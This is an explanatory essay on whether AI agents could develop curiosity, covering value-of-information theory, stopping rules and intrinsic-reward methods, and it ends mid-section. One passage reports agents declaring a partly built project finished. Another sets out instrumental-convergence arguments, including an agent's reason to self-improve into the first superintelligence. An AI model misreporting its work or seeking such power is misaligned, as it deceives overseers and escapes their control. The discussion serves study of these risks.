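# Whether and how curiosity-driven learning could arise in advanced AI agents

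## What counts as curiosity in a machine?

In curiosity-driven learning, an agent directs its own learning by seeking information it does not yet have. Psychologists began to study it experimentally in the 1950s, and computer scientists have built versions of it into learning programs since the early 1990s. It is now relevant to AI systems that work for long stretches without supervision, because the first plausible answer such a system reaches may be wrong, and only some of these systems keep testing after they reach one.

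Suppose an agent is fixing a software bug. It has read the bug report, found the function responsible and changed four lines. The new code looks right. The agent can submit it now, or it can first try to make it fail, for example by giving the function an empty list and checking the output.

Real agents differ widely in how often they write tests. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed recorded runs of six AI models on the same 500 repair tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one new test file in 83.6% of the tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so in 2.4%. The two solved similar shares of the tasks, 74.4% and 71.8%. GPT-5.2 may still have checked its work in other ways, since an agent can also run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code without saving it. Much of what the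 models put in their test files was closer to observing the program than to checking it. On the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 statements that print a value the program has produced, compared with 5 that check a value against what it should be.

This gap between the models is weak evidence of a difference in curiosity, or in any lasting motive, because a few added lines of instructions can switch the habit of writing test files on or off. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to write at least one test file, it began doing so on 93.2% of the tasks and solved 359 of the 500, as many as before. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model that had written test files almost every time, stopped on 68% of the tasks after being told not to write them.

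### One act, several motives

If the agent runs its function on an empty list, it is showing exploratory behaviour, which means acting in a way that brings in new information, whatever the reason. An agent might do this because it was told to test, because it is repeating a routine from its training, or even because it picks commands at random. We therefore can't infer the agent's goals from exploratory behaviour alone.

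The agent may run a test because it could reveal a hidden crash that would make the repair fail, in time to fix it. This is instrumental information-seeking, which means gathering information because it helps to reach some other goal. It stops when the answer can no longer affect that goal. Such an agent would not test the empty list if it knew that the surrounding program never passed one.

A curiosity drive is a tendency, built in or learned, to seek information without working out what use it will be, so it has no such stopping point. An agent with this drive might try the empty list simply because it could not predict the outcome, and might do the same in a part of the program unrelated to the bug. The philosophy paper *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* compares curiosity with hunger. Hunger serves to get nutrients into the body, but a hungry animal may just have an urge to eat the thing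 in front of it, with no thought of nutrients. A drive can therefore serve a purpose that the creature never considers. Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein argue that people have a curiosity drive because they are poor at foreseeing what knowledge will be good for, and would gather too little if they had to justify each inquiry in advance.

An agent that holds knowledge as a final value, wanting it for its own sake, can plan for it as other agents plan for money. It might put off a repair, ask for more computing time, or choose between jobs by how much each would teach it. An urge to investigate whatever odd thing turns up does not by itself produce such plans. Soares, in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, draws similar distinctions and argues that an AI's need for curious behaviour is no reason to expect it to value knowledge for its own sake. The writer Gwern adds,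 in a comment under the post, that an agent with an ideal exploration strategy could look driven by curiosity to a casual observer while placing no value on information in itself.

An agent's motives for seeking information are hard to tell apart by watching its behaviour. Kidd and Hayden (2015), in *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, describe the same difficulty with animals. A monkey will work at a colour-discrimination task just for a chance to look around. It may want the view for its own sake, or it may expect to see something useful. Evolution may also have favoured monkeys that gather information in most situations. Kidd and Hayden don't try to separate these cases, and define curiosity broadly as a drive state for information. That is reasonable for research on animals, but the motive matters more for an AI system because it affects what the agent will do in conditions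 nobody has yet observed, and what it would give up to find something out.

An experimenter can partly test whether information-seeking is instrumental by making the information useless and checking whether the search continues. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* reports that monkeys and pigeons will give something up to learn whether a reward is coming, even when they can do nothing to affect it. Either a drive or a final value would explain this. Instrumental information-seeking would explain it only if the animal has misjudged its situation, a possibility that Kidd and Hayden point out. Terminology varies, and the psychology paper *Curiosity or savouring?* uses "instrumental curiosity" for things like checking the stock market before investing and "non-instrumental curiosity" for things like scrolling through Instagram with no purpose.

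### The idea in psychology

Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who did much to make curiosity a laboratory subject, wanted to explain why a hungry rat may inspect something new before it eats. *Curiosidad y exploracion* (Berlyne, 1970), the Spanish version of a 1966 article, describes this behaviour, which was puzzling under the theories of the 1930s and 1940s because they traced behaviour to survival needs such as food, reproduction and the avoidance of injury. Berlyne proposed that the brain has to let one response go ahead while it holds back the rivals, and that the responses obstruct one another when it lacks the information to choose between them. Berlyne called the discomfort of that state "curiosity" and held that it pushes the animal to examine the particular thing that could resolve the conflict. A bored animal looking for stimulation of any kind was not curious in this sense. Novelty,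 surprise and incongruity set curiosity off, and all of them depend on a comparison, such as between a new thing and what came before it.

In one of Berlyne's experiments, people looked at a blurred picture and could press a key to replace it. Early results suggested that a sharp version of the same picture was a better reward than a sharp picture of something else. The sharp version also seemed most rewarding when the blur was moderate, so that viewers could make guesses but not confirm them.

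Loewenstein (1994), in *The psychology of curiosity*, described curiosity as a form of deprivation that arises when a person perceives a gap in their knowledge. *Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* explains that, under this "information gap" theory, curiosity should peak when the gap is of middling size, because someone who knows nothing of a subject cannot tell what is missing and someone who knows nearly all of it has little left to learn. Kidd and Hayden cite a trivia experiment that supports this prediction. People were most curious when they had some idea of the answer but lacked confidence in it, and they would even pay to see it, though they could have had it free after the session. By the same reasoning, if the code agent has no inkling that empty lists cause trouble, it cannot notice a gap in its knowledge there.

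Loewenstein's wording, in which people notice what they do not know, suggests that a curious creature must represent its own ignorance. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* objects that rats and pigeons also investigate new things, while researchers still dispute whether even monkeys can represent their own states of mind. It proposes instead that a signal of ignorance makes the animal investigate directly, without any thought like "I want to know". If that is right, a machine would need only an internal quantity that rises where its predictions are unreliable and affects what it does next to have a curiosity drive. Having knowledge as a final value would still require more, because an agent cannot plan for knowledge without representing it.

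Berlyne and Loewenstein both put an unpleasant feeling at the centre of their accounts of curiosity. The question about machines is what an agent does to get information and what motivates it to do so. Whether a machine feels curious is a separate question, and answering it would not establish what motivates the machine. As Soares notes, an AI might contain some process analogous to a human emotion that is not connected to its motivation in a comparable way.

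### Agent, policy and reward

Researchers who build curiosity into machines mostly work in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns by acting and receiving a score, called the reward. The agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and sees what happens. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it has seen. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on exploration by AI agents, writes the policy as π(a | H, g), the probability of taking action *a* given the history *H* of observations and actions so far and the goal *g*. In that paper's standard setting, a whole run earns a reward of 1 if the agent completes the task and 0 if it does not. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward.

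An extrinsic reward is a score for success at a task set from outside, such as making a working repair. An intrinsic reward is a training signal that the designers compute from the agent's own experience, with no outside task. For example, they might reward the agent according to how much its predictions have improved.

The word "intrinsic" describes where the training signal comes from. The trained agent may want something quite different, or have nothing that should be called a want. Natural selection shaped the appetites of people who had never heard of it, and a reward can likewise shape an agent that doesn't care about the reward. Training on intrinsic reward might therefore produce an agent that investigates unfamiliar things without caring about knowledge for its own sake, and training on extrinsic reward alone might produce the same behavior if investigating usually increased that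 reward.

Any agent that learns by acting faces a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. The usual laboratory version, which Kidd and Hayden describe, resembles a row of slot machines whose payouts the player can discover only by playing. The player exploits by choosing the machine that has paid best so far, and explores by trying another to learn about it, typically giving up some immediate payout. If the payouts drift, a player who never switches machines will not find out that another now pays more. People explore more when they have many turns left, which makes sense because they have longer to use what they learn.

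For the code agent, submitting the repair is exploitation and running another test is exploration. Exploring can greatly increase the amount of text the agent processes. When Chen and colleagues told Kimi K2 Thinking not to write test files, its input fell by 49% per task. It solved 304 tasks instead of 317, a drop small enough to be due to chance, though it could also be a real loss.

### How a language-model agent works

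The code agent is a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act, see the results and continue. The model itself is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a vast body of text well. In later training, which uses reward, the model attempts answers or tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, in reinforcement learning terms, the model is the policy and each token is an action.

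Exploration during this training comes mainly from random sampling. The model doesn't always choose the most likely next token, so its attempts at the same problem differ, and training can favour the better ones. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists rewards for novelty or curiosity among the more structured exploration methods that developers can add.

A language model's weights ordinarily stay fixed once it is in use. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a fixed map from context to next-token probabilities. What the model reads during a task changes the map's input but not the map itself. Amayuelas and colleagues would not call an agent curious if it only samples from such a map. They set four requirements for curiosity, including that the agent's predictions about its surroundings improve as it observes them.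 For open-ended settings they add a fifth, that the agent also choose for itself what to investigate. Their criterion is "computational, not behavioral": it concerns processes inside the system, which an observer cannot determine from a single test on an empty list.

The software around the model, known as a scaffold, turns it into an agent. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the scaffold supplied one tool, a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and appends the output to the text so far, and the model reads the longer text and writes its next command. A model's context window is the text it can take in at once, and long jobs overflow it. Developers then split the work into sessions, each of which starts with no memory of the last unless the agent has left notes in a file. As Anthropic puts it, the agent must decide what is worth remembering before it knows what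 comes next.

These limits affect when an agent stops looking. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window. *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of another Anthropic post, describes later sessions in which the agent found a partly built project and declared it finished. So an agent that submits untested code may have no motive to test it, but it may also have been running out of context or have started a new session with no record that the code still needed testing.

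## When does it pay to go on testing a plausible answer?

Submitting a plausible answer without testing it may be sensible. Testing takes time and computing power, and it improves a decision only if some possible result would change what the agent does. Decision theorists measure the benefit as the value of information, which is the expected gain from deciding after an observation instead of before it.

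The calculation uses the expected utility of each action, meaning the average of how good its outcomes would be, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each one is. Without a test, the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. With a test, it sees the result and then takes whichever action is best in light of it. The value of information is the difference:

VOI(E) = Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) − maxₐ EU(a)

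Here E is the test, eₖ is one of its possible results, P(eₖ) is the probability of that result, and EU(a | eₖ) is the expected utility of action *a* once the agent knows the result.

Suppose the code agent thinks its repair is right with probability 0.8. A right repair earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 30, and withholding the repair earns 0. Submitting it untested earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average, slightly better than withholding it. Now suppose the agent can first run a perfect test, which deducts 1 point. If it submits the repair only when the test passes, it earns 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average, or 7 after the deduction. Compared with submitting untested, the information is worth 6 points, and the agent gains 5 after the deduction.

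If a wrong repair carries no penalty, submitting without testing is worth 8 points. The test would still expose wrong repairs, but the agent would have no reason to withhold them, so the information would be worth nothing and running the test would waste a point.

| | A wrong repair loses 30 | A wrong repair loses nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 |
| Submit untested | 2 | 8 |
| Test, then submit or withhold | 7 | 7 |

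The agent is equally unsure of its repair in both columns, so whether an agent learns to test may depend on how its training grades wrong answers. If the agent could fix a failed repair, the test would have some value even without a penalty.

The value of a test also depends on how confident the agent is in its repair. With the penalty at 30 points, submitting beats withholding only if the repair is more than 75% likely to be right. A perfect test is worth the most at 75%, where it adds 7.5 points, because submitting and withholding then have the same expected score. It is worth only 5 points at 50%, where the agent is most uncertain whether the repair is right. If testing deducts 1 point, it is worthwhile when the agent's confidence is between 10% and about 97%.

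### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal Bayesian agent. Such an agent gives every possibility a probability and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. When it learns a fact, it adopts the probabilities it previously held on the supposition that the fact was true. The agent expects to do strictly better by looking before it decides if it thinks some result would make another action better than its original choice. Torsell (2024) points out in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Hosiasson anticipated the argument in 1931, as had Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note.

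The blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* sets out the proof. An agent that decides now must pick one action to serve for every possible result, while an agent that looks first can pick the best action for each. In symbols:

Σₖ P(eₖ) · maxₐ EU(a | eₖ) ≥ maxₐ Σₖ P(eₖ) · EU(a | eₖ)

The right-hand side equals the expected utility of deciding now, because averaging an action's expected utility over the possible results gives its current expected utility. The left-hand side is at least as large, because an agent that sees the result first can still take the same action whatever the result is.

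The guarantee concerns expected value, so true information can still leave you worse off in a particular case. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example in which sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so you would stay in. If you learn that it isn't raining, the average for going out rises to 10 and you go. If it turns out to be windy, you get 6 instead of the 8 you would have had without the information. Even so, finding out whether it is raining raises your expected score beforehand from 8 to about 9.3.

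The theorem needs several assumptions besides a free observation and an ideal agent. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists independence between the agent's acts and the state of the world, and consistency in its choices over time. What the agent learns must also be true, and exactly one of the possible findings must be true in any given situation.

Pettigrew shows what can happen when findings do overlap. In the example, a handkerchief is equally likely to be rose, teal or ochre. If it is rose or teal, its owner will tell you "rose or teal", and if it is ochre, "teal or ochre". You can take a bet that wins 3 points if it is teal and loses 2 otherwise. Before hearing the answer, you would refuse the bet, since it loses a third of a point on average. But either answer, taken at face value, raises the chance of teal to one half and makes the bet look good. True information would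 therefore lead you to accept, whatever you heard, a bet that loses on average. You could avoid this by considering how the owner chooses the answer, because you would then realise that "teal or ochre" always means ochre.

Other exceptions arise when looking changes the outcome. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography would spoil the novel by first finding out who the villain is. The paper also describes a psychologist who predicts which of two boxes you would choose with no information and puts a dollar in that one. You can expect to get the dollar if you choose uninformed, but if you first read a note that names the right box 90% of the time, you will follow it, and your expected winnings fall to 90 cents.

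The theorem can also fail for agents that don't maximise expected utility in the standard way. In Daniel Ellsberg's puzzle, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", apparently because they like to know the odds. If they learned that the ball was not yellow, both choices would be between red and black, and one of their preferences would have to reverse. Pettigrew shows that in one of the two choices they would pay to avoid finding out. The theorem also fails for evidential decision theory, under which an agent judges an action by what it would indicate about the world as well as what it would cause.

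Most of these exceptions matter little for software repair, since running a test does not usually change whether the code works. The handkerchief case is more relevant, because a report that all tests passed means little if broken code would have produced the same report. An agent that takes such a report at face value can end up worse off than one that never ran the tests.

### Costs and the stopping rule

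Real tests always use at least some time or other resources. Pettigrew subtracts the value of those resources from the test's expected benefit and compares the remainder with what the agent could gain by spending its time on something else. Under the resulting rule, the agent keeps testing until the next test would use resources worth more than the agent expects to gain from it.

Suppose the penalty is 30 again, but the test, which still deducts 1 point, now passes every right repair and catches only half of the wrong ones. If the agent submitted its repair untested, it would lose 0.2 × 30 = 6 points on average. Testing once halves that expected loss, saving 3 points. If the repair passes, the agent's confidence rises from 80% to 89%. Another test that catches half of the remaining errors would save about 1.7 points, so it is still worth running. After two passes the agent is 94% confident,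 and a further test would save only about 0.9 points, less than it deducts. The agent should then submit the repair, accepting a 6% chance of being wrong.

Thinking also takes time and resources. Good's ideal agent has already worked out everything that follows from what it knows, but a real agent may have to choose between acting and calculating further. The value of a computation is how much it is expected to improve the agent's decision, minus the loss from the time and resources it uses. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to the 1960s. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it between 1988 and 1991 and used it to control how a program searched for moves in the board game Othello.

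In the model that Hay and colleagues study, every computation costs the same amount, *c*. When the agent stops, it takes the action that looks best at that point, and it tries to maximise the expected utility of that action minus the total cost of its computations. They prove a limit on how many computations, N, the best policy will perform on average:

E[N] ≤ (value of perfect information) / c

Perfect information about the code repair is worth 6 points, so an agent that loses 1 point per test should not average more than 6 tests. With the test that catches half the errors, the agent averages 1.9 tests, because it always runs one and needs a second 90% of the time.

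Hay and colleagues also show that an ideal agent may deliberate so long that it loses more reward than the decision is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, and the agent loses a small amount of reward each time it simulates the uncertain option. Whenever its simulated successes and failures are equal in number, its beliefs are the same as when it started. It then has the same reason to run another simulation, regardless of how much reward it has already lost. It will almost surely stop eventually, but no fixed number of simulations is guaranteed to be enough.

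An agent can go wrong by applying the stopping rule one test at a time. Suppose it is 90% confident in a repair, and its only test fails 80% of wrong repairs and 40% of right ones. One failure would leave the agent 82% confident, which is still enough to submit, so a single run of the test is worth nothing. But if repeated runs fail independently, two failures would lower its confidence to 69%, and it should then withhold the repair. The two runs together are worth about half a point, so they are worthwhile if each deducts, say, a tenth of a point, but an agent that looks only one test ahead will never start. Hay and colleagues prove that this short-sighted rule may stop too soon but never continues when the best policy would stop. Pettigrew compares a long inquiry to a series of dental procedures, where some steps make things worse on their own but the whole series is still worth having.

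It can be rational to check something twice. Pettigrew describes someone who packed a bottle of hot sauce three days ago and was 99% sure then, but is now only 90% sure, because memory is less reliable than sight. Opening the bag again restores the lost confidence. A language-model agent may be in a similar position at the start of a new session, when it has only a note that it tested the code in an earlier one.

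An agent usually can't calculate the exact value of every possible test or computation, so it needs a simpler signal of when to investigate. *When Should Agents Explore?* (Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues, 2021) describes game-playing agents that began exploring when recent rewards differed from their predictions. On two Atari games, agents that spent a tenth of their time exploring learned better with this trigger than when they explored at regular intervals. The experiment was small, with three training runs per game, but it suggests that the timing of exploration matters as well as the amount.

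### Knowledge that an agent can use again

So far, each test has informed a single decision. Now suppose that wrong repairs lose no points, so each task earns 8 points on average, and that the agent can run a different test, which deducts 5 points and shows why a fifth of its repairs go wrong. The agent can then get every repair right and earn 10 points per task. Because the test adds only 2 points per task, it isn't worth running for a single task, but it is for three or more. Over twenty tasks, it adds 40 points, or 35 after the deduction.

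Whether the test is worthwhile also depends on how much the agent cares about later tasks. If it gives each task half the weight of the one before, the gains are worth 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, which always stays below 4. The test is then never worthwhile, even if the tasks go on forever. The agent must also be able to keep what it learns, for example in a file of notes, or it can't use the reusable part of the discovery on later tasks.

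Learning can be worthwhile even when an agent doesn't know which tasks are coming. Pettigrew extends Good's theorem to agents that are unsure what decision they will face, as long as they take account of what they learn from facing it. An agent may therefore have good reason to learn how a whole codebase works before anyone has reported a bug in it. The benefit still has to outweigh the effort of studying, and it depends on how likely the agent thinks the knowledge is to be useful.

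### Would agents with very different goals all seek knowledge?

If knowledge is useful for many tasks, it may also be useful for many goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argues that AI systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully, because sufficiently advanced systems will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. Such a drive need not be a curiosity drive, and Omohundro's systems pursue knowledge because it serves their goals.

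In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot. If it can make its algorithms more efficient, or learn faster within its domain, it will play better from then on, so it has a strong reason to look for such improvements. A careless change might alter its goals, so it also has reason to study itself closely before changing itself.

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them, a claim Bostrom calls "instrumental convergence". An agent that wants only to count the grains of sand on a beach and one that wants only to calculate digits of pi could both benefit from thinking more clearly, and Bostrom expects such agents to value many kinds of information.

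Good's theorem supports this up to a point, since the proof holds whatever the agent wants. But it shows only that free information does no harm on average. Information is useful only if it might change a decision, and it is worth gathering only if the benefit outweighs the time and resources it takes. An agent that wants to count grains of sand has a reason to study surveying methods but no apparent reason to study the history of chess.

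Bostrom accepts these limits. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own, and an agent may prefer to know less if acquiring or storing knowledge takes a lot of resources. Bostrom gives the example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it needs less once it has settled.

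Omohundro and Bostrom differ on how far an agent would go in correcting its own reasoning. An agent whose preferences run in a circle, or whose probabilities don't fit together, can lose money to someone who offers it a clever series of bets. Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove every such weakness, including ones that nobody yet exploits, unless the fix would take too many resources. Bostrom replies that an agent which never expects to meet such a bettor loses little by leaving some of its beliefs inconsistent, and saves the effort of fixing them. Bostrom's view fits the stopping rule better, because there is little benefit in finding a flaw that will probably never affect the agent's results.

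When inquiry takes almost no time or resources, though, the same reasoning can lead to a great deal of it. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it might check that there really are 32 and that they all meet the specification, then check again in case it made a mistake. Each check gains less than the last, but if the agent has nothing better to do and the checks use up nothing it values, it has no reason to stop. The limit that Hay and colleagues derived also grows without bound as *c* approaches zero. Such an agent might look endlessly curious even though it values inquiry only as a way to make sure of its paperclips.

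Large investments in knowledge also make sense only if the agent has a long horizon. Omohundro's robot has a strong reason to improve its learning because it expects to play chess for the rest of its existence. If it cared only about the current game, it would be like the code agent with one task left, and most improvements would not be worth the resources they took. Bostrom similarly argues that an advanced agent might leave technology undeveloped if it gave little weight to the future. In his account, an agent has the strongest reason to improve its own intelligence if it has nearly unlimited goals and could become the first superintelligence, which would let it shape the long-term future.

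These arguments concern what an agent has reason to do, but a real system may not notice that a test would be worthwhile. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognising such reasons. Even so, an agent often has to judge how valuable a discovery would be before it knows what there is to discover. Wojtowicz, Chater and Loewenstein's explanation of human curiosity starts from this difficulty. The same difficulty gives designers a reason to reward an AI agent directly for learning.

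## How is curiosity built in as a reward?

Designers can get an agent to gather knowledge before anyone knows what it will be good for by adding an intrinsic reward to its training. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the agent's total reward at each step as:

r = rᵉ + β · rⁱ

Here rᵉ is the extrinsic reward, rⁱ is the intrinsic reward, and β sets how much the intrinsic part counts.

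Adding an intrinsic reward matters most when success is rare. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed agents in a simulated maze of nine rooms. An agent earned a reward of 1 if it reached a goal in the room furthest from its starting point, and nothing otherwise. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, so training had no success to reinforce. Agents that also received an intrinsic reward typically learned to reach the goal every time.

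Extrinsic rewards can also mislead. An agent that follows them will get stuck if each small improvement leads towards a dead end. *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) argues that curiosity helps here because the agent ignores the misleading reward for a time and learns a variety of skills, one of which may lead to a solution.

### Rewarding prediction error

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent when its predictions turn out wrong. The agent has a model of its surroundings that predicts what it will observe next, given its current situation and its action. The intrinsic reward is the surprisal of what actually happens:

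rⁱ = −log p(s′ | s, a)

In this formula, *s* is the current state, *a* is the action, *s′* is the next state, and *p* is the probability the model assigned to *s′* beforehand. With logarithms to base 2, an event assigned a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one assigned 12.5% has 3 bits. The model keeps learning from what the agent observes, so familiar places yield less and less reward and the agent moves on to others.

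When the observations are images, researchers usually measure surprise as the squared distance between the predicted and the actual observation. Predicting every pixel is difficult, and much of the effort is spent on details that don't matter. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent's model will never predict the position of each leaf, so the error stays high and the agent keeps watching, although the leaves have no effect on it.

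Their solution is to measure the error only on features of the image that are connected with the agent's actions. They train one network, φ, to condense each image into a list of numbers, and another to work out from two successive lists which action the agent took in between. The positions of the leaves don't help with this task, so training gives φ no reason to encode them. The intrinsic reward is then the error in predicting the features:

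rⁱ = (η/2) · ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

Here φ̂(s′) is the predicted list of features, φ(s′) is the actual list, and η is a scaling factor. An agent trained only on this reward, with no points from the game, crossed a large part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros.* It then explored later levels faster than an agent starting from scratch. However, the features may leave out something important that the agent can't immediately affect.

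Burda and colleagues trained agents of this kind without extrinsic reward in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and used the game scores only for evaluation. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because in some games an agent can score well just by staying alive. The curious agent outscored one that acted at random in 75% of the Atari games when it used the features that Pathak and colleagues had proposed, and in 70% when it used features from a network with fixed random weights.

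In the game *Breakout*, a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, and the pattern of bricks becomes harder to predict as more of them disappear. A curiosity-driven agent therefore kept the ball in play and earned points as a by-product. It received no penalty for dying but learned to avoid it, because dying returned it to the start of the game, which it could already predict. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both sides in *Pong*, their rallies eventually grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

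These results are impressive for agents that never saw a score, but outscoring random play is a low bar, and in a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than random. Burda and colleagues also suggest that this reward suits games because designers build them so that players make progress by seeking out new things. Codebases aren't designed that way, so a code agent that sought out whatever it could not predict might never reach the bug.

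### The noisy TV problem

Some things are surprising because the agent hasn't learned about them yet, and others because they are random. Only surprises of the learnable kind provide information gain, which is how much an observation is expected to reduce uncertainty about how the world works. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove that, for an ideal Bayesian predictor, average surprise is the sum of two parts:

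expected surprisal = information gain + irreducible noise

Suppose an agent can toss either a coin it knows is fair or a biased coin that lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time. The agent considers the two biases equally likely, so it expects heads with 50% probability on the first toss of either coin, and either result gives 1 bit of surprise. The agent learns nothing from tossing the fair coin. With the biased coin, an agent that already knew the direction of the bias would still average 0.47 bits of surprise per toss, so the remaining 0.53 bits are information gain.

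| Toss | Fair coin: surprise | Fair coin: information gain | Biased coin: surprise | Biased coin: information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Second | 1 bit | 0 | 0.68 bits | 0.21 bits |
| Third | 1 bit | 0 | 0.59 bits | 0.12 bits |
| In the long run | 1 bit | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprise has no preference between the coins at first. After one toss of the biased coin, it does better by switching to the fair one and tossing it forever. This is called the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which the agent finds a television showing static and gets stuck watching randomness it can never learn to predict.

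Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment by adding a television to their maze and an action that changed its channel at random. The agents then took much longer to learn to reach the goal, although some reached it reliably after enough training.

An agent can run into the same problem without a television. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which a player searches a temple for treasure. To prevent agents from memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the software sometimes repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. An agent near a doorway therefore could not predict whether one more step would take it into the next room. The agent rewarded for prediction error ended up going back and forth between two rooms. A test that passes or fails at random could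 have the same effect on a code agent.

Rewarding an agent for surprise can make it learn less than it would by acting at random. Elmoznino and colleagues trained agents to play Mastermind, in which a player guesses a hidden code of coloured pegs. With accurate feedback, the agent trained on surprise did about as well as one trained directly on the task. They then chose one colour in each game and randomly replaced any peg of that colour in a guess before giving feedback. In this version, the agent trained on surprise learned less about the code than an agent that guessed at random. In another task, agents had to learn the shape of a curved surface by measuring its height at points they chose, some of which gave noisy readings. As training went on, the measurements chosen by the agent trained on surprise became more surprising but less useful for predicting the surface.

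### Learning progress and information gain

Schmidhuber also proposed a remedy in 1991, which was to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions. This learning progress is the difference between how well the model predicts an observation after learning from it and how well it did before:

rⁱ = log p(s′ | s, a; θ_new) − log p(s′ | s, a; θ_old)

The symbols θ_old and θ_new stand for the model before and after the update. Tossing the fair coin earns nothing, because the model still gives heads a probability of 50% afterwards. If the biased coin lands heads, an ideal model raises the probability of heads from 50% to 82%, which earns 0.71 bits, more than the information gain of 0.53 bits. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that, when trials are independent, learning progress is on average at least as large as information gain.

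Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner developed a curiosity reward for robots in 2007. A robot with this reward should spend its time on things it is getting better at, and move on from things it has mastered or can't learn.

Learning progress is harder to compute than surprise because it requires comparing two versions of the model on the same observation. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues wrote that they knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it. Hou and colleagues have since proposed one. They train a second network, *g*, to predict how large an error the previous version of the model would make in a given situation. The reward is that predicted error minus the current model's actual error:

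rⁱ = g(s, a) − log(squared error of the current model)

If the agent watches static, both terms are high and roughly cancel out. Using the old model's expected error matters because a comparison with one saved copy can be negative even when the agent has learned something. Hou and colleagues prove that their reward is zero when there is no information gain and that, under a further condition, it is zero only in that case. The proof assumes that noise follows a bell curve and is the same everywhere. In their experiments, which included noisy environments, the method explored more of a 3D maze and earned higher Atari scores than the existing methods they compared it with.

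A designer can also use information gain itself as the reward. The agent gives a probability to each hypothesis θ about how its environment works and updates these probabilities after every observation. Its reward is the size of the change:

rⁱ = KL( p(θ | h, s′) ‖ p(θ | h) )

Here *h* is everything the agent had observed before, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the biased coin lands heads, the agent's belief that the coin favours heads rises from 50% to 90%, and the formula gives 0.53 bits.

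Elmoznino and colleagues treat this as the ideal reward for exploration, since it leads the agent to reduce its uncertainty about the environment as fast as possible. But it requires a list of every hypothesis and an exact update of all their probabilities, which is out of reach except in small problems. A common substitute is to train several models and reward the agent for visiting places where their predictions disagree:

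rⁱ = Varᵢ[ fᵢ(s, a) ]

Here fᵢ is the prediction of model *i*, and Var is the variance across the models. With enough data, all the models should predict the same average grey for a screen of static, so their disagreement should disappear even though each is still wrong about every frame.

Even a perfect measure of information gain does not account for what the information is for. If the code agent is 80% sure of its repair, a perfect test provides 0.72 bits of information whether or not there is a penalty for a wrong repair, but the test is useful only if there is one. An agent trained only on information gain would have the same incentive to run the test in both cases. It would also have the strongest incentive when it was most uncertain, which is not always when the test is most useful.

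### Visit counts and random network distillation

A simpler approach is to count how often the agent has been in each state and reward it for going where it has seldom been:

rⁱ = 1/n(s) or rⁱ = 1/√n(s)

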